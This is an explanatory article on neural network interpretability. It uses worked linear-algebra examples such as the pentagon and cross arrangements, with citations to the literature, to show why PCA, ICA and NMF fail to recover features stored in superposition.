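# Why PCA, ICA and NMF on Activations Cannot Recover Superposed Features

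## Activations, features and superposition

Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) are standard methods for describing a large table of numbers with a small set of directions. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. ICA finds directions whose coordinates are as statistically independent as possible, and NMF approximates a non-negative table as a sum of non-negative parts. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained neural networks represent and compute, have applied these methods to the numbers inside networks, hoping that each direction would correspond to a property a person could name. The methods have trouble doing this when a layer represents more such properties than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition.

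### The activation matrix

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers, and each layer outputs d numbers, one for each of its neurons. For a single input, these numbers form the activation vector x. Stacking the vectors for N inputs as rows gives the N × d activation matrix. N is usually much larger than d. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model.

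Each activation vector x is a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector v of length one, and reading x along v means taking the dot product v·x, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Each neuron corresponds to the direction with a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere, so reading x along it gives the neuron's output. But there are infinitely many other directions, and the meaningful directions need not be among the d that correspond to neurons.

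### The linear model

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Its coefficient measures how strongly the property is present and is zero when the property is absent. The linear model says that each feature i adds its own feature direction wᵢ to the activation vector, in proportion to its coefficient fᵢ:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = Wf

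Here W is a matrix with d rows and n columns, whose columns are the feature directions, and f is the list of n coefficients. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) adds the conditions that the coefficients are never negative and that they are sparse. Sparse means that at most k of them are non-zero on any one input, where k is much smaller than d. A real layer also has a constant offset, which one can subtract, and some residue that no feature explains.

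The step from features to activations is linear, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, no weighted sum of pixels detects a dog. It is not obvious that the contributions of such features should add up in the activations, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an image network. The activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball summed to approximately the vector for a picture of both. Ten further examples gave the same result, while the raw pixels did not add up in this way.

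The linear model has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle in a plane, which a single direction with a single strength does not describe. Such exceptions hardly matter for judging PCA, ICA and NMF, because these methods have difficulty with superposition even where the linear model holds exactly.

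### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes it hard to interpret a layer one neuron at a time. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues mention one in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are not rare. According to the essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the neuron's variance.

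Some apparent polysemanticity is an artefact of language. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studies inputs that contain words with several senses, and finds that about 57% of the input pairs that activate a supposedly polysemantic neuron share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses may just be tracking the word. Shared words can't explain a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. There are two candidate explanations for that case, and they call for different remedies.

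One cause of polysemanticity is rotation of the feature directions relative to the neuron axes. With two neurons and two features, the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1) give each neuron one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but no information is lost, and reversing the rotation separates the features again. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas the angles between feature directions do not. More generally, whenever n is at most d and the feature directions are independent, even if they are not perpendicular, there is a basis (a set of d independent directions) in which every feature has its own coordinate, and the only problem is to find it.

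The other possible explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (n > d). The layer then has too few neurons for each feature to have its own. A change of basis can't fix this, because any basis has only d directions.

How likely rotation is depends on the kind of layer. Elhage and colleagues imagine multiplying all of a network's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at its input, by an arbitrary invertible matrix and multiplying the next weights by its inverse. The network would behave exactly as before, so the original coordinates were not special. Many layers, however, apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately. The same change of coordinates would then alter the output. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which gives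 its features some reason to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the neurons of the MLP layers have a privileged basis by construction. The residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, does not. In measurements, the division is less clear. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched each unit of one language model with the most correlated unit of another, then repeated the matching after rotating the coordinates at random. The average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models, so the native axes are better than arbitrary directions. They are still well short of the best available, since a rotation optimized for agreement did considerably better.

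Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than these two. Shi and colleagues describe networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own, in which random initialization put several features on the same neuron and training left them there. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives an example where mixing is part of the computation. A small network can multiply two numbers a and b by approximating the squares of a + b and a − b and subtracting one from the other, and its neurons then respond when either number is large. So a layer full of polysemantic neurons is not by itself evidence of superposition, and researchers still disagree about how far real layers are in superposition.

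### Why sparse features make superposition worthwhile

When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. An active feature then produces a false signal when the network's activations are read along another feature's direction, an effect called interference. Elhage and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that networks store extra features despite this interference, and of the conditions under which they do. They trained small networks to compress n synthetic features into fewer than n dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. When the features were usually active, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions, with the most important features in perpendicular directions, much as PCA would. As the features became rarer,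 the networks stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

Shi and colleagues work through a small example in which two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, must be represented in a single dimension. If the dimension represents only one feature and the other is always read as 0, the expected squared error is p. Alternatively, the features can share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that x = f₁ − f₂, with a positive value read as the first feature and a negative value as the second. This fails only when both are active and cancel, so the expected error is 2p². At p = 0.1 the errors are 0.1 and 0.02, so sharing reduces the error by a factor of five. Above p = 0.5, sharing gives the larger error. Sharing works better for sparse features because, as p falls, the probability that both are active falls much faster than p itself.

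### Two senses of recovery

"Recovering the features" of a layer can mean finding the columns of W or finding f for a particular input. The first is dictionary recovery and the second is coefficient recovery, where a dictionary is a set of any number of directions whose weighted sums form activation vectors. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

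An example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows that coefficients can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is known exactly. They store the colours red, green and blue as three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dark red with coefficients (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink with coefficients (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of the three colours cancel. The original colour therefore can't be identified from the point alone. Allowing at most two colours at a time rules out the salmon and every other alternative, so this sparsity constraint makes the coefficients unique without a third dimension.

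Even then, a linear readout may fail. In the one-dimensional example above, the best linear prediction of f₁ from x explains only half of f₁'s variance, however rare the features are, whereas clipping negative values of x to zero recovers f₁ nearly perfectly when the features are rare. The features need not be a linear function of the activations just because the activations are a linear function of the features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues complain that researchers routinely conflate the two.

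Activations can determine at most the set of directions of the dictionary's columns. They don't determine the columns' order or their lengths, since doubling wᵢ and halving fᵢ leaves x unchanged. If coefficients cannot be negative, the sign of each direction also matters, because a feature that moves x along wᵢ is different from one that moves it along −wᵢ.

### The pentagon and the cross

Two small examples, both in d = 2 dimensions, make it possible to check any method against a known answer.

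The pentagon has five features, whose directions have length one and stand 72 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.31, 0.95), w₃ = (−0.81, 0.59), w₄ = (−0.81, −0.59), w₅ = (0.31, −0.95)

Each feature is active with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and an active feature has a coefficient drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. No feature is active on 59% of inputs, so x is at the origin. Exactly one feature is active on 33% of inputs, and two or more are active on the remaining 8%. In a plot, the activations form five spokes with a thin scatter of points between them, and a person could easily identify the feature directions.

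Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have a dot product of −0.81. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the same figure to show interference. If features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, reading along w₁ gives 1.31 instead of 1. If only feature 1 is active, reading along w₂ gives 0.31 instead of 0. The networks of Elhage and colleagues learned the pentagon when they had to store five equally important, equally rare features in two dimensions.

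The cross has four features, one along each half of each axis:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1, 0), w₃ = (0, 1), w₄ = (0, −1)

Their coefficients follow the same rule as in the pentagon. The horizontal coordinate of x is f₁ − f₂ and the vertical one is f₃ − f₄, so the cross consists of two copies of the shared dimension described earlier, at right angles. Features on different axes do not interfere. Two features on the same axis interfere as much as two directions can, but both are active on only 1% of inputs. The toy networks also produced this arrangement. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rare enough, the network dropped it and the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs.

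Both examples specify W, but a researcher studying a trained network has only the activation matrix. As Levine stresses, the directions and the coefficients are both unknown. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that assuming the linear model or superposition does not guarantee that a fitted dictionary is the right one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that, for any invertible n-by-n matrix M, the directions WM with the coefficients M⁻¹f produce exactly the same activations as W with f. Choosing between these solutions therefore requires a criterion beyond good fit. PCA, ICA and NMF each use a different one. Sparse coding uses another, explaining each activation vector with as few directions as possible, and sparse autoencoders approximate sparse coding at scale.

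## Counting what d directions can separate

PCA and ICA use different criteria, but both return at most d directions, and researchers usually ask NMF for fewer than d. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early post on the subject, described a practical problem: many of the best-known ways to extract features reduce the number of dimensions, whereas superposition calls for more directions than dimensions. Having fewer dimensions than features limits how many feature directions these methods can return, and also how accurately anyone can read the coefficients, even if every feature direction is known.

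### A list of d directions

Each direction can equal at most one feature direction, so a list of d directions contains at most d of the n feature directions. In the pentagon, the list leaves out at least three of the five. In a layer with 768 dimensions and 6,144 features, it leaves out at least seven in eight.

A researcher could get several times d candidate directions by pooling those from PCA, ICA and NMF, or by running ICA separately on several subsets of the inputs. This would avoid the limit on the number of directions, but reading the activations along the extra directions would add no information, because every reading is a weighted sum of the same d numbers.

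### Reading all the coefficients

Suppose that someone already knows W exactly and wants only the coefficients. A linear readout is a matrix R with one row per feature, and it gives the estimates

f̂ = Rx = RWf

The entry of RW in row i and column j is the response of reading i to feature j. The diagonal entries are the gains, which should all be 1, and the other entries are interference, which should be 0. A perfect readout would therefore make RW equal to the n-by-n identity matrix.

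RW cannot equal the identity when n > d. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. RW has rank at most d, because its output is computed from the d numbers in x, while the identity has rank n. Adding rows to R does not raise this limit, because the extra readings are computed from the same d numbers.

The squared entries of RW − I must also sum to at least n − d, which limits how close RW can be to the identity. Because RW has rank at most d, it maps at least n − d perpendicular unit vectors of coefficients to zero. For each such vector u, (RW − I)u = −u, which has length one. The sum of a matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared output lengths over any n perpendicular unit vectors, so these vectors alone contribute at least n − d. In the pentagon, one of them has all five features at equal strength. The five directions sum to zero, so x is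 zero and every linear reading is zero.

Shi and colleagues connect this sum to the error in the coefficients. If the coefficients are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the expected squared error of a linear readout is at least (n − d)σ², out of a total variance of nσ². The readout therefore explains at most a fraction d/n of the variance, averaged over features. This limit is 40% for the pentagon, 12.5% for 6,144 features in 768 dimensions, and one half for two opposed features in one dimension, as in the earlier example. Making the features sparser doesn't raise the limit. Correlation between features can raise it, because if two features always have the same strength, for example, there is one fewer quantity to recover.

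### Isolating a single feature

Overlap between feature directions doesn't by itself prevent a researcher from reading one feature accurately, if they are willing to read the others badly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction that represents a feature from the direction along which one reads it. Suppose two features are represented by w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.71, 0.71), which are 45 degrees apart. Reading along w₁ picks up 0.71 of the second feature. Reading along r = (1, −1) gives 1 for the first feature and, because r is perpendicular to w₂, 0 for the second.

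Now add a third feature with w₃ = (0, 1). To exclude both the second and third features, r would have to be perpendicular to w₂ and w₃. These vectors span the plane, so r must be 0, which excludes the first feature as well.

In general, a linear readout r can isolate feature i if and only if wᵢ lies outside the span of the other feature directions, meaning it is not a weighted sum of them. If wᵢ is such a sum, any r perpendicular to all the other directions is also perpendicular to wᵢ, so its gain on feature i is zero. If wᵢ lies outside the span, its component perpendicular to the span is non-zero, and rescaling that component gives a readout with gain 1 and no interference.

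If n > d directions are in general position, any d of them span the whole space. The n − 1 directions left after removing any one therefore still span it, so a linear readout cannot isolate even one feature. The feature directions in a layer need not be in general position, however. For example, five features can form a pentagon in a plane while a sixth is perpendicular to it. A linear readout then recovers the sixth perfectly, even though there are six features in three dimensions. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, an important feature sometimes had its own dimension while the others shared the rest. But when n > d, at most d − 1 features can have their own dimension, because the others need at least one dimension between them.

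Between perfect isolation and none there is a scale. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a quantity called leverage:

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

The leverage hᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The best readout of feature i with gain 1 has a squared interference of 1/hᵢ − 1, summed over the other features, which is zero only if hᵢ = 1. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, hᵢ is also the fraction of feature i's variance that the best linear readout explains. The leverages of all n features sum to d, so raising one feature's leverage lowers the total left for the others. In the pentagon, each feature has a leverage of 2/5 = 0.4 and therefore a squared interference of 1.5.

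### How much the directions must overlap

The simplest readout uses the feature directions themselves, R = Wᵀ, so the interference between two features is their overlap wᵢ·wⱼ. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors sum to at least n²/d − n.

The proof uses the matrix of overlaps, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most d eigenvalues are non-zero, so the sum of their squares is at least n²/d, which it reaches when d of them equal n/d. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes n, so the squared off-diagonal entries sum to at least n²/d − n.

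There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest overlap can't be below the average, and must be at least

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

in absolute value. This is the Welch bound. According to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009), it became a standard tool for designing signals in communications and radar. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a set of directions attains it only when all the overlaps have the same size and the directions cover the space evenly. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane do so, with overlaps of −0.5.

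In the pentagon, each feature has two overlaps of 0.31 and two of −0.81. Their squares add up to 1.5 per feature and 7.5 in total, which equals the minimum, 25/2 − 5. The largest overlap in size, 0.81, is above the Welch bound of 0.61 because the overlaps are not all the same size. No other arrangement would lower it, because any five lines through the origin of a plane include two that are at most 36 degrees apart, and the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.81.

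A least-squares readout of the pentagon, R = 0.4Wᵀ, reduces the total squared error of RW − I from 7.5 to 3, the minimum n − d, by shrinking every reading. An active feature reads as 0.4 of its true strength, and the interference shrinks to 0.12 and −0.32, so the ratio of interference to signal is unchanged. Borobia and colleagues therefore compare readouts only after rescaling each gain to 1. They prove that the total squared error is then at least n²/d − n for every linear readout, including those whose directions differ from the feature directions.

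| | Pentagon | Cross | d = 768, n = 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest average share of variance explained linearly, d/n | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Smallest average squared interference per feature, n/d − 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 7 |
| Welch bound on the largest overlap | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.034 |
| Actual largest overlap, ignoring sign | 0.81 | 1 | depends on the arrangement |

The last column shows that high-dimensional superposition can cause substantial interference even when each overlap looks harmless. An overlap of 0.034 corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees, so the bound allows all 6,144 directions to be nearly perpendicular. But a feature's squared overlaps with the other 6,143 add up to at least 7 on average, compared with a squared signal of 1. If every feature were active at full strength with a random sign, the interference would typically be 2.6 times the signal.

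Random directions come close to this minimum. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036, although the largest overlap among 6,144 of them is about 0.2. Borobia and colleagues found that, under the best linear readout, the average squared interference of random directions was at most 0.05% above the minimum. They also measured 40 released sets of directions, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, and found interference 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of a model stayed within 0.7% of it, which suggests the excess comes from what the trained model represents. The directions a sparse autoencoder finds are only estimates of the feature directions. If the estimates are roughly right, real features overlap somewhat more than random directions do, and a small average overlap is not evidence that a network has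 arranged its features well.

### Why removing features one at a time fails

Without superposition, a researcher could search for features one by one, projecting each interpretable direction they find out of every activation vector and then searching what is left, much as in the Gram–Schmidt process. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition rules this out, even if the first direction is a true feature direction.

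Projecting out w₁ means replacing x with x − (w₁·x)w₁. This removes the first feature, but it also removes the part of every other feature direction that lies along w₁. In the pentagon, w₁ is horizontal, so only the vertical coordinate survives:

w₂ → (0, 0.95), w₃ → (0, 0.59), w₄ → (0, −0.59), w₅ → (0, −0.95)

Features 2 and 3, whose directions were 72 degrees apart, now point the same way, so a strong instance of feature 3 looks exactly like a weaker instance of feature 2. The only direction left is (0, 1), which is not a feature direction. Projecting it out as well leaves nothing, so the procedure ends after two steps with only one feature correctly recovered.

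In a high-dimensional layer, the damage is gradual. Projecting out one of 768 dimensions removes about 0.13% of a typical other feature's squared length. After 700 removals, a typical remaining feature has lost 91% of it. Even if each removal corresponded to a genuine feature, the other 5,444 features would now share 68 dimensions, which is about 80 features per dimension, up from 8. The search ends after 768 steps, with at least 5,376 features still not found.

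Subtracting f₁w₁ from each activation vector, instead of the whole projection, would leave the other features intact. But this requires knowing f₁ for every input, and the linear reading w₁·x mixes f₁ with interference from those other features.

### Reading a known feature approximately

The totals above include interference from all n features, but only a few are active on any one input. If k features are active, the interference in a single reading is of order √(k/d), regardless of n, according to *The Ball and the Box* (2026). With 20 features active at full strength in 768 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.16. A researcher who knows one feature's direction can then usually tell whether that feature is on.

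Reading every feature is harder because there are many more chances for a large error. Suppose the 6,144 directions are random and a feature counts as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. With the same 20 features active, the readings of the other 6,124 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.16. About six of them exceed 0.5 by chance, so the list of active features has about 20 correct entries and 6 false ones. With five features active, the standard deviation falls to 0.08 and there are almost no false entries.

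How many active features a layer can tolerate depends on the guarantee one wants. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random directions and a fixed set of k active features with strengths of at most 1. All n readings are within ε of the true coefficients, except with probability δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

leaving aside noise. With 768 dimensions, 6,144 features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this covers up to six active features. A guarantee for every possible combination of active features is much more demanding. It holds if k times the largest overlap stays below the permitted error, and with a largest overlap of 0.2 that allows only two.

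Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log n dimensions are enough for this stricter guarantee, and that no choice of feature and readout directions does much better. Adding a bias and an activation function to each reading does not help much either. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that if each feature is either on or off, and we only need to know which are on, well-spread directions and a threshold can identify every combination of up to about √d active features and most random combinations of up to about d/log n.

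Nonlinear methods that search for a sparse explanation of each activation vector need fewer dimensions than linear methods, about k log(n/k). For a million features of which 100 are active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model layer with 4,096 dimensions lies in between. These estimates set the unknown constants in both formulas to 1. The linear estimate also goes beyond what Garg and colleagues prove, because for these values their lower bound applies only to errors above 2.2, and no coefficient exceeds 1. The example shows how fast the linear requirement grows with k, but it does not establish that linear reading fails at 4,096 dimensions. Vompa's result indicates that linear reading can succeed on typical inputs with far fewer dimensions than the worst case requires.

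All these results assume that the feature's direction is known. Someone with labelled examples of a feature can estimate its direction and read the feature well, even in a layer where PCA, ICA and NMF would never return that direction.

### Two features on one axis

The count of d directions treats w and −w as different. Each axis includes both, so if coefficients cannot be negative, w and −w can each represent a different feature, and d axes can match up to 2d feature directions.

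In the cross, the four features lie along two axes, and the sign of each coordinate shows which feature on that axis is active, unless both are. For example, if f₁ = 0.7 and f₂ = 0.4, the horizontal coordinate is 0.3, the same as if f₁ were 0.3 and f₂ were inactive. Two features on the same axis are active together on about 2% of inputs, counting both axes.

This does not contradict the rank argument, because reading the two sides of an axis separately is a nonlinear step. The small toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained stored features in such opposed pairs over a wide range of sparsity levels.

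Opposed pairs still no more than double the number of features that a basis can match. In the layer with 768 dimensions, they would raise it to 1,536, a quarter of the 6,144 features. ICA can find the axes of the cross because the cross's two coordinates are independent, but two axes give only four directions, too few for the pentagon's five features.

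## Running principal component analysis

PCA cannot find even the axes of the cross, because it chooses directions by the variance of the activations along them, and in the cross that variance is the same in every direction.

### The procedure

PCA starts by subtracting the mean activation vector μ from every row of the matrix. Coefficients are never negative, so the features' contributions usually don't average to zero, and without centring the first component often points towards μ. Centring also moves an input with no active features from the origin to −μ, so a reading of zero no longer means that nothing is active.

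The next step is to form the d-by-d covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the N inputs. The diagonal holds each neuron's variance, and the other entries measure how pairs of neurons vary together. For a direction v of length one, the readings v·x have variance vᵀCv. Some researchers first divide each neuron's output by its standard deviation, so that a few neurons with large outputs don't dominate the result. This stretches the activation space and changes the angles between feature directions, so it can change the components considerably.

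The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. The component with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component has the greatest variance among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Finally, the researcher chooses how many components to keep. Keeping all d only rotates the centred activations. Keeping m of them replaces each activation vector with its projection onto m directions, and the average squared error equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. No other m directions give a smaller error, which is why PCA compresses data so well. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 90% or 99% of the variance. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* compares 14 criteria for choosing the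 number of components on six gene-expression datasets, and the criterion it proposes gave very different results from most of the others.

### What the covariance leaves out

PCA uses nothing about the activations except their mean and covariance. If the features are independent and all have variance σ², the covariance is

C = σ²WWᵀ

Replacing W with WQ, where Q is any n-by-n orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), leaves the covariance unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity and so (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. The columns of WQ are mixtures of the original feature directions, so the covariance can't distinguish the original directions from these mixtures. This ambiguity remains when the features have unequal variances, because we can scale each direction by its feature's standard deviation and repeat the argument. *Blind Source Separation* (2016), a tutorial on recovering signals from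 mixtures, also concludes that the covariance determines the mixing matrix only up to an orthogonal factor.

This problem arises even without superposition. Take the earlier pair of directions 45 degrees apart, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.71, 0.71), and suppose that the two features are independent, each with variance 1. The first principal component is (0.92, 0.38), halfway between the two directions, with variance 1.71. It responds equally to both features. The second is (−0.38, 0.92), with variance 0.29, and it responds to the features equally but with opposite signs. Neither component is a feature direction, even though both features are fully recoverable from this layer.

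PCA recovers the features when their directions are perpendicular and their variances all differ. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proves this for uncorrelated features when there are as many features as dimensions. When the variances are equal, PCA cannot recover even perpendicular features, because, as *σ-PCA* (2023) explains, every rotation fits the data equally well.

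Multiplying a feature direction by C shows what goes wrong in general. For independent features with directions of length one,

Cwᵢ = σᵢ²wᵢ + Σ σⱼ²(wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. For wᵢ to be a principal component, this sum must either be zero or point along wᵢ. It is zero if wᵢ is perpendicular to every other feature direction, and it can point along wᵢ in a very symmetrical arrangement. Overlapping directions without such symmetry satisfy neither condition.

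Extra knowledge about W can make the covariance sufficient to identify it. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the sparsest mixing matrix that reproduces the covariance is the true one, apart from the order and signs of its columns. The result might suit a layer in which each feature affects only a few neurons. But it covers only square matrices (n = d), and ordinary PCA doesn't look for the sparsest matrix.

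### From the pentagon to a large layer

In the pentagon, each coefficient has a mean of 0.05 and a mean square of 0.0333, so its variance is 0.0333 − 0.0025 = 0.0308. The five directions are evenly spaced, which makes WWᵀ equal to 2.5 times the identity. The covariance C is therefore 0.0771 times the identity. Every direction is an eigenvector with the same variance, so any two perpendicular directions are equally valid principal components. C contains no information about where the five spokes point, although a person would notice them immediately in a plot.

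Software will still return a definite pair of components, because the variances in a finite sample differ slightly by chance. With 10,000 inputs, the two eigenvalues typically differ by about 4%, and another 10,000 inputs would produce a different pair of components.

Deliberately changing the data also changes the components. If feature 1 is active on 20% of inputs instead of 10%, the variance along w₁ rises to 0.103 and the components become (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the first is a feature direction. If feature 2 becomes more frequent instead, both components turn by 72 degrees, although the network is the same.

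The covariance of the cross is also a multiple of the identity, with a factor of 0.0617. Unequal frequencies help more here, because PCA returns both correct axes if the horizontal features are active more often than the vertical ones.

In a large layer, exact ties between eigenvalues are unlikely, and with enough data PCA may give nearly the same answer every time, but this consistency doesn't make the answer right. If 6,144 independent features have equal variance σ² and random directions in 768 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of C range from about 3.3σ² to 14.7σ², even though no feature is more prominent than any other. The first component gets its high variance from small overlaps with thousands of features. A typical overlap is 0.05, only slightly above the 0.036 for a direction chosen at random.

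### Rare features

A feature that is active with probability p, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, has variance p/3 − p²/4. For small p this is about p/3, so a rare feature contributes little variance even if it is strong when active.

Suppose a layer has ten features with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.001, all in perpendicular directions. The rare feature has its own component, but that component accounts for only 0.1% of the variance. A researcher who keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance will keep ten and lose the rare feature.

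Real features can be much rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes). At p = 0.000001, a feature has about 90,000 times less variance than at p = 0.1.

Under superposition, a rare feature generally has no component of its own. Its direction is spread over many components, so discarding the low-variance ones shortens its vector and makes it harder to distinguish from other features.

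### Linear networks and correlated features

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into five dimensions, some with a final ReLU and others fully linear. The linear networks learned only the five most important features, however sparse the features were. The networks with a ReLU stored additional features as sparsity increased. The squared error of a linear reconstruction depends only on the features' means and covariances, so neither a linear network nor PCA can exploit the fact that sparse features are rarely active together.

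Another experiment used six features in three correlated pairs, stored in two dimensions. The two features in a pair, a and b, were always active together, but with independent strengths. When the pairs were rarely active, the networks arranged the six directions in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the pairs became active more often, each pair was gradually represented only by its principal component, (a + b)/√2, and the networks dropped the difference, (a − b)/√2, until the solution was equivalent to PCA. If a pair is active on half of all inputs, the sum has four times the variance of the difference, so a network with room for only one loses less by keeping the sum.

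Once a pair has fully collapsed, the activations contain only the sum, and no method can separate a from b. But PCA can merge correlated features even when the network keeps them apart. Suppose a and b have equal variances and are positively correlated, and the layer stores them along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The components are then (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), again the sum and the difference. A component that responds to both fur and ears may therefore correspond to something the network represents, or it may only reflect that fur and ears tend to appear in the same pictures.

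### PCA on a narrow set of inputs

Correlated features also provide the best argument for using PCA despite superposition. In larger toy networks, features that occur together tended to have nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues trained one such network on two groups of correlated features and found very little superposition within each group. If real networks behave the same way, a researcher could restrict the data to a narrow set of inputs, such as pictures of animals, and assume that the features active there are not in superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggest that researchers might then be able to use PCA with confidence.

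Even when the features' directions are perpendicular, PCA can separate them only if their variances differ. In these experiments, all the features in a group become active together, and their strengths are independent and have the same distribution, so their variances are equal on the inputs where the group is active. PCA would find the subspace that the features span, but not their individual directions.

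Elhage and colleagues have a different reservation about local bases. They want to show that a model will never behave in certain harmful ways, and that requires an account of the model that holds for all inputs, including inputs unlike those in the data. Another of their toy networks stored two groups of three features in three dimensions, as an octahedron, with each feature directly opposite one from the other group. PCA on either group could at best return the same three axes, so a researcher who labelled the axes using one group would have the wrong labels for the other.

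### Rotated bases in vision networks

Much of the early evidence about directions other than neurons comes from image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that gave the largest readings along individual neurons and along random directions. They did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, which classifies photographs. The random directions looked just as meaningful as the neurons, and one of them picked out dogs with brown heads.

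Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this visual inspection with a count. They compared each of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer with a large set of labelled visual concepts, checking whether the unit was active in the parts of the image that showed the concept. After a random rotation of the layer, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, although the rotated activations contain the same information. Partial rotations reduced the count less. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both of the networks tested. In the experience of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), described in *Feature Visualization*, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons, which they found consistent with both groups' results. They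 also wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions.

Superposition may help explain why random directions look meaningful. In the pentagon, every direction is within 36 degrees of a feature direction, so the largest readings along it come mainly from the nearest feature. The top few examples can therefore look coherent even for a random direction. The test Bau and colleagues used is harder to pass by chance, because a unit must match the correct regions across a whole dataset. Their result is also a reason for caution about PCA, since a full set of principal components is itself a rotation and may mix concepts that individual neurons kept separate.

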